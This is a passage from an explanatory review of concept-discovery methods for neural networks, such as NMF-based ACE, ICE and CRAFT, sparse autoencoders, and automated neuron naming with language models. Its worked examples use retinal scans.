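ICE normally uses the last convolutional layer. In many networks, the only steps after this layer are to average the activations over all positions and take a weighted sum for each class, so the class score splits exactly into contributions from the concepts. Suppose the three patches make up one whole image and the weights for a class are (1, 0.5, 0.5). The scar concept (1, 0, 1) has a weight of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and an average strength of 4/3, so it contributes 1.5 × 4/3 = 2 to the score. The vessel concept contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. The score is 3 plus a constant, and the doctor can see that two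 thirds of the 3 comes from the scar.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, PCA and k-means using 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, NMF came close and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the activations with their PCA or NMF reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent.

They then tested whether people could understand the concepts. Each of 157 participants saw images with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. In three set-ups with different networks or images, participants were right 74, 63 and 81 per cent of the time with NMF, 66, 45 and 79 per cent with k-means, and 38, 40 and 57 per cent with PCA. NMF clearly beat PCA, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only in the second set-up. The stronger argument for NMF over k-means is therefore its closer match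 to the network's predictions.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first set-up, people were about 78 per cent confident with both NMF and PCA, but those who saw PCA concepts got barely half as many answers right as those who saw NMF concepts. A clinician who says that a concept makes sense should therefore also be asked to recognize it in new images.

### How many concepts to ask for

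The analyst has to choose how many concepts NMF will find. With one concept, the best direction for the three patches in the table is roughly (0.47, 0.75, 0.47), a blend of scar and vessel. It leaves a quarter of the activations' squared size unexplained and reconstructs the first patch as about (0.9, 1.4, 0.9), as if it contained a vessel. With three concepts, NMF may return the three patches themselves. The reconstruction is then perfect, but it is also perfect with two concepts, so the analyst can't tell from the error that the third concept is just the other two combined.

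With real activations, there is rarely a clear point where adding concepts stops reducing the error. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the reconstruction kept matching the network's predictions more closely up to 50 concepts. They suggest deciding how accurate the reconstruction must be, then choosing the number of concepts that achieves it. For their study with people, they used 10 concepts for each class and showed only the five with the largest weights.

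Using too many concepts can also distort the ranking. Suppose NMF splits the scar concept, which contributed 2 to the score, into round and irregular scars that contribute 1 each. Both now rank level with the vessel, although the network hasn't changed. ACE produced a similar split when it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network distinguishes them. The doctor could check how each type of scar affects the class score, and if the effects are always the same, she can safely merge the two concepts.

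### Following a concept into earlier layers

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses NMF, as ICE does, but on square crops of the images. Crops fill the whole input, so they need no grey background, and many networks were already trained on crops. Late layers pull images of the same class together, which can blend several concepts into one cluster that nobody can interpret. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops in which that concept is strongest and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer, which gives sub-concepts.

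Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other volunteers, who had to find the odd one out among five crops of the same class. With sub-concepts, accuracy rose from 70 to 75 per cent among the experts, which could be chance (p = 0.18), and from 61 to 67 per cent among the others (p = 0.043). Participants also saw crops that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and about three quarters of the time they judged the sub-concept the better fit. Any narrower group would be expected to fit better, so the recursion has at best a small benefit, and only for non-experts.

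In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) look for concepts at many layers and measure the links between them. They segment images by clustering each layer's activations instead of pixel colours. In one common network, the average segment grows from 4 per cent of the image at the first of four layers to 48 per cent at the last. ACE's segments cover about 2 per cent at every layer, although later layers combine information from much larger areas. To measure the links, Kowal and colleagues adapt TCAV to test whether a step towards a concept in an earlier layer brings the activation in a later layer closer to a concept there. In a network that recognizes tow trucks, for example, "wheel" and "asphalt" feed into "wheel on the road".

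The links can help locate an error. When a network misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw, Kowal and colleagues found that it had matched the wheel and handlebar to tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and background to rickshaw concepts from the second layer on. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the hood. In a more general test, subtracting discovered concepts from the activations reduced accuracy faster than subtracting random directions did.

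Kowal and colleagues also try to avoid setting the number of segments by hand. They use the silhouette method, which takes each point's average distance to its own cluster, a, and to the nearest other cluster, b, and divides (b − a) by the larger of the two. The best number of clusters is the one with the highest average value. By the last layer, they found only about two concepts for each class, typically the object and its background, while ICE extracts 10 and CRAFT 25. Part of the difference comes from the size of the segments, since there are few other concepts to find if each segment covers half the image.

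### Measuring and locating a concept's influence

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies the strength of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records how the class score varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is the share of this variation that remains, on average, when all the other concepts stay fixed:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

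Here Y is the class score and Mᵢ is the random multiplier for concept i. In the retinal example, the scar contributed 2 and the vessel 1, so Y varies as 2M₁ + M₂. Variance grows with the square of the contribution, which gives the scar an index of 4/5 and the vessel 1/5. Unlike a derivative, the index reflects the effects of large changes and interactions between concepts. But the index has no sign, so a concept that strongly lowers the score gets the same index as one that strongly raises it. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

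To show where a concept appears in an image, CRAFT computes how the concept's strength changes with each activation, then traces this back to the pixels. This produces a saliency map for one concept instead of for the whole class. In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear while shovelling snow. The maps showed the ski trousers concept on the astronaut's legs.

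Fel and colleagues measured how useful the explanations are by having people study a network's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predict its answers on new images. A utility score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
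| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the first task, which used a biased network that classified wolves and huskies, CRAFT raised people's accuracy from 62 to 94 per cent. The maps accounted for a good part of the gain. On leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best saliency method. On foxes, where the task was to understand difficult errors, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. A hospital would most want help with errors of this kind, so it should not expect too much from CRAFT based on the wolf and husky result.

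CRAFT also has practical limits. It needs enough images of the class, and NMF can return different concepts on different runs, although Fel and colleagues saw little variation in practice. CRAFT also requires activations without negative numbers, a condition that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats. Layers that end by replacing negative numbers with zero meet this condition, but other layers may need a different factorization.

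### Concepts with several dimensions, and better segments

All the methods so far represent a concept by a single direction or point, but some concepts vary in more than one way. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) instead represents each concept by a subspace, such as a plane. It clusters the activations and applies PCA to each cluster to find the few directions along which its members mainly lie. Another subspace holds everything the concepts leave out.

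Suppose an image has the activation (3, 2, 1), the class weights are (1, 1, 2), and the only concept is the plane of the first two neurons. The concept contributes 3 + 2 = 5 to the class score and the remainder contributes 2. The parts always add up to the full score, so the doctor can see that the concept accounts for 5 of the 7 points and that she has no explanation for the other 2. This breakdown differs from the completeness score discussed later, which measures accuracy. Like the exact version of ICE, the breakdown works only if the layers that follow are linear.

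People found MCD's concepts hard to tell apart. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, keeps MCD's mathematics but changes the image pieces it starts from. The new method, HU-MCD, gets these pieces from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on human-drawn outlines to outline objects and their parts. HU-MCD sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments in an image.

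HU-MCD also avoids ACE's grey background, which can affect the network's response. It sends a mask through the network along with the image, and at each layer it drops the values that depend only on the area outside the segment. The first layer still receives the full image, because the segments follow the outlines so closely that applying the mask there could erase the shape of an object such as a tyre. For segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD trims the edge, since the outline of a large background would otherwise reveal the object in front of it.

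In a test similar to the ICE study's, Grobrügge and colleagues had 41 participants match highlighted regions to concepts for classes such as airliners, zebras and police vans. The participants were right 70 per cent of the time with HU-MCD, 43 per cent with ACE and 31 per cent with MCD. They found 67 per cent of HU-MCD's concepts recognizable, compared with 46 per cent of ACE's and 50 per cent of MCD's. ACE's 43 per cent is far below the 99 per cent in its own intruder test, because telling five concepts of one class apart is much harder than spotting an image that doesn't belong. The study didn't include ICE or CRAFT, so it doesn't show whether HU-MCD improves on them.

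Clear segments could make an explanation easier to read without making it more faithful to the network, so Grobrügge and colleagues also removed and restored concepts in order of importance. They plotted accuracy against the share of the image covered, which stops large concepts from looking important merely because of their size. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in the removal test, but its lead over MCD was smaller in the restoration test. It also found human hands among the concepts for a species of frog, presumably because people often hold the frogs in the photographs.

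The improvement depends on a segmentation model that has learned from people which parts of a picture belong together. That works well for wheels and hands, but it may not for retinal scans, where doctors have to learn to see the useful boundaries. HU-MCD also discards segments that cover less than 1 per cent of the image, which would exclude nearly every microaneurysm. An eye hospital would have to lower this threshold and would probably need a segmentation model trained on outlines drawn by specialists.

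## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

ACE, ICE and CRAFT explain one class at a time and return at most a few dozen concepts per class. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can look for thousands or millions of concepts across everything a layer responds to. An SAE is a small network that, like NMF, represents each activation of a larger network as a weighted sum of directions, with no negative weights, but it usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the layer stores concepts in much the same way. Researchers call each learned direction a feature, whether or not anyone can interpret it, and the whole set a dictionary.

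### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

The encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

z = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

Here a is the activation for one input, such as a patch of a retinal scan, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W detects one feature, and z lists the strengths of the features. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results to get â, the reconstruction of a. The vector b is roughly a typical activation, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The numbers in c set how strong the signal for each feature must be before the feature becomes active.

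Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

Loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all n feature strengths times a number λ that the analyst chooses. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives every direction a length of 1. Without a rule like this, training could halve all the strengths and double the lengths of the directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

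Suppose a layer has two neurons, b is zero, and a patch has the activation (3, 4). An SAE could represent this as 3 along (1, 0) plus 4 along (0, 1), or as 5 along the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are perfect. With λ = 1, the penalty is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so using the single feature gives a lower loss.

Whether the single feature is better depends on the other patches. If the first neuron tracks laser scars and the second tracks blood vessels, the direction (0.6, 0.8) means "scar and vessel in a ratio of 3 to 4". When scars and vessels occur in widely varying proportions, this direction fits few patches and the SAE does better with two separate features. When they nearly always occur in this ratio, the SAE will probably learn the combination, even if later layers use scars and vessels for different purposes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka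 Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition and gives the example of an SAE that learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

The penalty also makes the strengths too low. If the single feature has strength s, the loss is (5 − s)² + s, which is lowest at s = 4.5, below the correct value of 5. This effect, called shrinkage, grows with λ, so raising λ to get fewer active features makes the strengths less accurate.

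Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid the penalty altogether by using the TopK function:

z = TopK(W(a − b))

TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, and training then minimizes only the reconstruction error. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder projects the activation (3, 4) onto each of them. The strengths are 3, 4 and 5, and using all three would give (6, 8), twice the activation. With k = 1, only the strength of 5 remains, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) is exactly (3, 4). In tests on language models, TopK reconstructed activations better than the penalty did with the same number of active features, and the difference grew with the size of the dictionary.

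A fixed k means that a blank patch of retina gets as many active features as one full of lesions. Bussmann and colleagues use a version called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature strengths across a batch of inputs. The average number of active features per input is still k, but a patch full of lesions can have more than a blank one.

### Training an SAE and inspecting its features

The analyst chooses a layer, collects its activations, sets the dictionary size and λ or k, trains the SAE, then checks the reconstruction and examines the features. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activation, as each patch of an image does in a convolutional network. The researchers ran 40 million passages of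 text through the model and sampled 250 activations from each. They trained on 8 billion of these, using each only once, because more data seemed to make the features sharper. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

They found no single number for judging whether a run had worked. A measure based on information theory, for example, didn't match how interpretable the features looked. They therefore used the reconstruction error, the number of features that were ever active, and their own inspection together.

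They also replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where 0 means deleting the layer's output and 100 means leaving it intact, reconstructions from the 4,096 features scored 79 and those from the 131,072 features scored 94.5.

This scale can make an SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and it scored 98.2 per cent on a scale of this kind. Yet when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much computation. Deleting the activations they studied does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. A hospital should instead compare the retinal network's grades with and without the reconstruction, separately for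 each grade.

To interpret a feature, an analyst starts with the inputs that activate it most. One of the 4,096 features responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. Arabic script accounted for 98 per cent of activations above a strength of 5, but only 25 per cent of the weakest ones. An analyst who looks only at the strongest examples will therefore overestimate how specific the feature is to Arabic script.

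For this reason, Bricken and colleagues drew examples evenly from the whole range of strengths when they compared features with neurons. One of the researchers rated both on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Ratings from a single team member are weak evidence for the exact figures, but the gap is very large.

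Clear examples show what activates a feature but not whether the network uses it. When the researchers set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE was trained only on the activations, not on their effects on the output, so this test was an independent check.

### From thousands of features to millions

Researchers did not yet know whether SAEs would work on large models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

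Many features were easy to recognize, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for errors in computer code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to it in pictures, although the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text. For 82 per cent of the features they sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so searching through neurons would not have found most of them. Changing the features also changed the model's answers. When the researchers raised the strength of the code-error feature, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they lowered it far below zero, the model ignored a real one.

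Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the dictionary with 34 million features. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how common it was. If N of a dictionary's features were ever active, a concept that appeared in roughly one of every N tokens had about an even chance of having its own feature. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features for the same chance. Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries were probably too small by several orders of magnitude, and that finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than training the model did.

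If a similar rule holds for images, a dictionary would need about 100,000 active features to include one for a sign that appears in one of every 100,000 patches. A doctor who finds no feature for microaneurysms therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't use them. The dictionary may be too small, or several broader features may represent the sign together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify New York City.

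Large dictionaries also waste much of their capacity on dead features, which never activate. In the study of Claude, 2 per cent of features in the smallest SAE stayed inactive over 10 million tokens, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. This left only about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million features in use.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives one possible cause of dead features, a large offset shared by all activations. Each feature's strength then depends mostly on how well its detector lines up with the offset and hardly at all on the input, so TopK chooses the same k features every time. For 8,192 features and k = 64, the share of dead features approaches 1 − 64/8,192, or 99.2 per cent. This is a theoretical limit for random detectors, not a measured rate. Subtracting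 a typical activation first, as the formulas above do, should remove much of the offset.

Researchers can also revive dead features during training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues started each detector as a copy of its feature's direction and added a term to the loss that trains dead features on the remaining error. Only 7 per cent of their 16 million features were dead, compared with up to 90 per cent in tests without these measures. A hospital should check a feature that looks dead against scans of rare diseases before discarding it, since the sample may have contained no cases.

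**What the features leave unexplained.** The residual a − â can contain concepts too rare for the dictionary, but a bigger dictionary may not eliminate the residual entirely. When Gao and colleagues plotted the error against dictionary size, the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

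Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which isn't a single direction. An SAE could reconstruct this circle well with a separate feature for each day, but an analyst might then miss that the seven features form a cycle. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that every concept is a direction. A group of features with similar directions that activate in turn as the input changes gradually may indicate a concept with several dimensions. The analyst can then plot the group's activations together, or use a method such as MCD that gives each concept several dimensions.

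### Features that split and features with gaps

In feature splitting, a feature from a small dictionary breaks up into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing computer files as random-looking strings of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 512 features, a single feature was active on all such strings. A dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 features, and one of 16,384 had many more.

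Two of the three features were easy to interpret because one responded mainly to letters and the other to digits. The researchers understood the third only after they decoded the strings and found that it responded to those containing ordinary text. The distinction between letters and digits also affected the model's predictions. The software that divides text into tokens merges neighbouring digits, so a token with a single digit is never followed by another digit, and the digit feature made the model less likely to predict one there. Splitting revealed something the network had learned that the researchers hadn't thought to look for.

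Bricken and colleagues conclude that the exact number of features may matter less than one would expect, because a small dictionary can act as a summary of a large one. Bussmann and colleagues are more worried, because if "punctuation mark" splits into "comma", "full stop" and "question mark", the dictionary lacks the general concept, even though the network may use it. They also cite an earlier finding that when the dictionary doubles, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. An analyst who trains SAEs of several sizes can see both the general concept and its parts. With only one size, the number of features for a concept is a poor guide to its importance, and splitting can lower the concept's rank, as it does with NMF.

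Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature remains, but it stops responding to some cases because a narrower feature responds to them instead. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small language model trained on simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Sue" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

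This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the network represents "female" and "Lily" as two directions at right angles, and the word "Lily" has a strength of 1 on both. Two separate features give a penalty of 2. A single feature along the diagonal between them reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the "Lily" feature includes the female direction and the general "female" feature stays off. TopK has the same problem, because combining the two features frees one of the k places for another feature.

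An analyst who inspects only the inputs that activate the general feature won't notice the gap, because all of those inputs are female words. To find the gap, someone has to collect examples of the concept independently and check whether the feature is active on each. For a feature that seems to represent bleeding in the retina, a doctor could give the model scans with every type of bleeding she knows and look for types that don't activate the feature. If she used the feature to flag scans for review without this check, she could miss every case of one type.

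Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce absorption by changing the loss. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

Loss = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, and the sum runs over several values of m, such as 300, 1,000 and 3,000. The full loss also has a small term that discourages dead features. If the "Lily" feature is number 800, the first 300 features have to reconstruct "Lily" without it, so the female feature needs to stay active. As a result, earlier features tend to be general and later ones more specific.

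Researchers compared a standard SAE with a Matryoshka SAE on artificial data whose general and specific concepts they had defined. The standard SAE's general features switched off when a specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed on. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and made it easier to detect or remove a chosen concept, but their reconstructions were slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs' performance on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. It also notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run.

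Hospitals need to be careful with the order of the features. Features come early if they help to reconstruct many activations, so the feature for a rare sign that decides the diagnosis may well come last.

### SAEs on vision and medical networks

The method carries over to images with little change, as in the SAE that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) addresses the instability of SAEs on vision models, where small changes to the training images can produce quite different dictionaries. The paper compares five ways of learning a dictionary on four models and finds that older methods are more stable than standard SAEs but reconstruct the activations less well. An archetypal SAE improves stability by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. With the three patches from the NMF example, (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 2), the direction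 (1, 1.5, 1) is allowed because it lies halfway between the first two, but (2, 0, −2) is ruled out because no weighted average of these patches has a negative entry.

This keeps the features close to things the network has represented, but it can't isolate concepts that always occur together. If the data contained only the mixtures (2, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 1), no weighted average of them could give a pure scar or a pure vessel. The doctor would need to add images that show each sign alone.

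In medicine, researchers mostly apply SAEs to foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images for reuse in different tasks. *SCALE* (2026) does this for pathology. Digital slides of tissue are very large, so the method works on small tiles, and a network called UNI2-h represents each tile with 1,536 numbers. The SAE has 12,288 features, eight times as many, and uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty like the SAEs at Anthropic. *SCALE* treats each feature only as a candidate for a visible pattern in the tissue, which is sensible because the SAE's training includes no information about what a pathologist would recognize.

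In pathology, *EXPOSE* (2026) uses SAEs to get descriptions of tissue that stay reliable when the source of the images changes, and *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) applies named features to the system pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. In radiology, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) examines a model that works with images and text.

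In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report that their SAEs accounted for up to 94.1 per cent of the variation in a foundation model's representations of medical images. Ten features were enough to recover up to 87.8 per cent of the performance on later tasks. The sparse features could also be used to find similar images and images that match a written description.

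A doctor could inspect 10 features, but not 12,288. Using so few loses at least 12.2 per cent of the performance, and since both figures are the best results, other cases will have lost more. The 5.9 per cent missing from a reconstruction of 94.1 per cent could also be important, because the reconstruction error measures variation in the activations, not how much a sign matters to a patient. A microaneurysm that covers a tiny part of the retina may contribute very little variation. Before relying on such an SAE, the eye hospital should take scans in which microaneurysms are the only sign of disease and check that the network still grades them correctly from the reconstructed activations.

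## Putting names to the concepts found

A doctor who learns that feature 4,071 of an SAE raised the grade of a scan cannot use that information until someone says what the feature stands for. The feature's name is a hypothesis about every input that activates it, usually based on a handful of them. The name can be too broad or too narrow. It can also describe the inputs correctly and still mislead people about how the network uses the feature.

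### Naming by people

People who look at the same examples don't always choose the same name, as the one-word test with ACE's concepts showed. There are also too many concepts to inspect one by one, since ACE could return as many as 25,000 across all ImageNet classes.

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a visual browser for collections of this size. It runs ACE on an image classifier, drops concepts whose TCAV scores fail a t-test, and groups similar concepts from different classes, so that the stripes of zebras and lionfish appear together. Users can move from these groups to a single class or image and attach their own labels. Two related tools, ConceptExtract and NeuroCartography, are meant for specialists. ConceptExtract lets them correct ACE's image pieces by hand, and NeuroCartography groups neurons that respond to the same images.

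Ten people without expertise in deep learning tried ConceptExplainer in sessions that averaged 86 minutes. They said which concepts of a class they could understand, compared similar classes such as police vans and ambulances, and looked for what seven kinds of vehicle had in common. Most found the tool easy to learn. Several checked their reading of a concept by looking at similar concepts. This is useful because a name that fits those concepts equally well is too broad. But some concepts had no visible theme, and participants got stuck on them. Four participants also had trouble finding a concept's segment in an image.

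Huang and colleagues recorded ratings and comments but did not record whether the names were right, so the study doesn't show that a browser makes naming more accurate. Its most concrete result was that a couple of participants noticed that some ImageNet photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers.

### Naming by language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to name every neuron in an older model, GPT-2. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 first received text with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of the neuron. The news site The Decoder gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The closer these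 predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description's score.

The comparison should use inputs that played no part in the naming. Suppose the three patches that activate an SAE feature most strongly all show microaneurysms, so a model or a doctor names the feature "microaneurysms". Ten new patches then give these strengths, where 3 or more counts as active:

| New patches | Strengths | How the name does |
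|---|---|---|
| 3 with dark microaneurysms | 9, 8, 7 | Correct |
| 2 with pale microaneurysms | 2, 1 | False matches: the name fits, but the feature is inactive |
| 2 with small haemorrhages | 6, 5 | Missed: the feature is active, but the name doesn't fit |
| 3 with healthy tissue | 0, 0, 0 | Correct |

The name fits only three of the five patches that activate the feature, and the feature is active on only three of the five patches that fit the name. If a model used the name to predict a strength of 10 for every microaneurysm and 0 for everything else, the correlation between its predictions and the real strengths would be 0.47, where 1 is perfect. The three patches that activate the feature most strongly are again all microaneurysms, so someone who looked only at those would not notice the problem. The name "small dark spots" would fit all ten patches.

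Researchers call this kind of mistake an interpretability illusion. The examples that activate a feature most strongly have more in common than the feature requires, and people include the extra part in the name. Looking at examples from the whole range of activation strengths helps, as it did with the Arabic-script feature, but not if the collection itself is too narrow. In a set of scans without haemorrhages, even the test on new patches would miss half of the problem.

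Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing the neurons' activations on them. Some descriptions probably scored low because the neuron responds to several unrelated things, which no short phrase can cover. GPT-4 also predicted the activations from the descriptions, so a low score can mean that it made poor predictions from a good description.

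Even a high score does not show what the network does with the neuron. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or could help to count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, also from 2023, tested whether neurons named by GPT-4 were active on all inputs that fitted their names and on no others, and whether they carried the named concept's influence through the network. Even the names with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their names implied.

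### Naming what a vision network has learned

Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) applied the idea to images in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*. They take the 50 images that activate a neuron most and keep the 36 that are most alike according to CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They arrange these in a grid and ask GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, what the images have in common. GPT-4V can answer with any phrase, whereas many earlier tools were limited to a fixed list. Keeping only similar images makes a neuron easier to name, but it also discards evidence that the neuron responds to several things.

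To test a neuron's name, a language model lists closely related concepts. For "golden retriever" these would be other dog breeds, because pictures of cars or birds would make the test too easy. An image generator then makes 50 pictures of the concept and 50 of the related ones. The score is the share of pairs, one picture from each set, in which the picture of the concept activates the neuron more strongly.

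The score depends heavily on the choice of counterexamples. In the retinal example, five patches with microaneurysms and five without make 25 pairs. The strengths 9, 8 and 7 each exceed those of all five counterexamples, while 2 and 1 exceed only those of the three healthy patches, so the score is 21/25, or 0.84. If three more haemorrhages, with strengths 6, 5 and 4, replace the healthy patches, the score falls to 15/25, or 0.6, even though the feature and its name are the same. A hospital would also need real scans for this test, unless it had an image generator that could produce realistic microaneurysms.

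Hoang and colleagues tried their method on the first 100 neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier. Each of these neurons stands for one class, so the right answer is known. They obtained interpretable names for 99, compared with 11 for an earlier tool called FALCON. But an interpretable name can still be imprecise. The neurons for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads were all named "sharks". The scoring test might not catch this, because a hammerhead neuron may respond more to any shark than to a ray. The neuron for the tench, a freshwater fish, was named "people holding fish", which is wrong as a class name but could be a useful warning about the photographs.

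Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, label neurons without generating written descriptions. They use CLIP and similar models, which turn images and text into points in the same space. SemanticLens takes the images that activate a neuron most strongly, crops them to the relevant part, averages their points and picks the closest label from a list that the user supplies. If no label is closer than empty text, the neuron stays unlabelled. Users can also search the space by typing a word such as "watermark" to get the neurons whose images match it best.

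In one ImageNet classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found more than a hundred neurons related to dogs but none for Angus or Hereford cattle. Among the unlabelled neurons that mattered for the class "ox", they found some for watermarks, palm trees and Indian people, who appear in the training photographs as farmers ploughing with oxen. They then generated pictures that showed an Indian person, a cart and palm trees but no ox. The network ranked "ox" among its top five answers for more than half of these pictures. This supports the names better than a good match with the top images would, because the researchers used the names to predict the network's behavior and the prediction held. In each of 26 other classes, the network relied partly on spurious or background concepts, such as snow for shovels.

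Dreyer and colleagues describe SemanticLens as working without human input, but people had to look at the unlabelled neurons to find the palm trees. SemanticLens also starts from each neuron's top images, so it could repeat the mistake in the microaneurysm example. Dreyer and colleagues give two descriptions of neuron 179 in one layer: long-furred animals on green grass, and an Indian person. One description may be a misprint, or the neuron may respond to both.

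### Concepts that have no word

A neuron may also represent something that people have no word for, as OpenAI noted in 2023. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for such concepts. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. People have yet to work out the general idea behind the move. They also want new words for concepts that look familiar. For example, the name "sentiment neuron", which researchers gave to a neuron in a language model, encourages people to assume that the neuron tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment.

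One objection to naming a concept is that a long description in ordinary words would work just as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible, but reply that people can't easily reuse it or combine it with other words, as they do with "house" in "houseboat". They also concede that having a word for a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

Their method works on language models, which represent each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new token, put it into instructions such as "give me a … answer", and train only its embedding on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They freeze the rest of the model, so it behaves exactly as before when the new token is absent.

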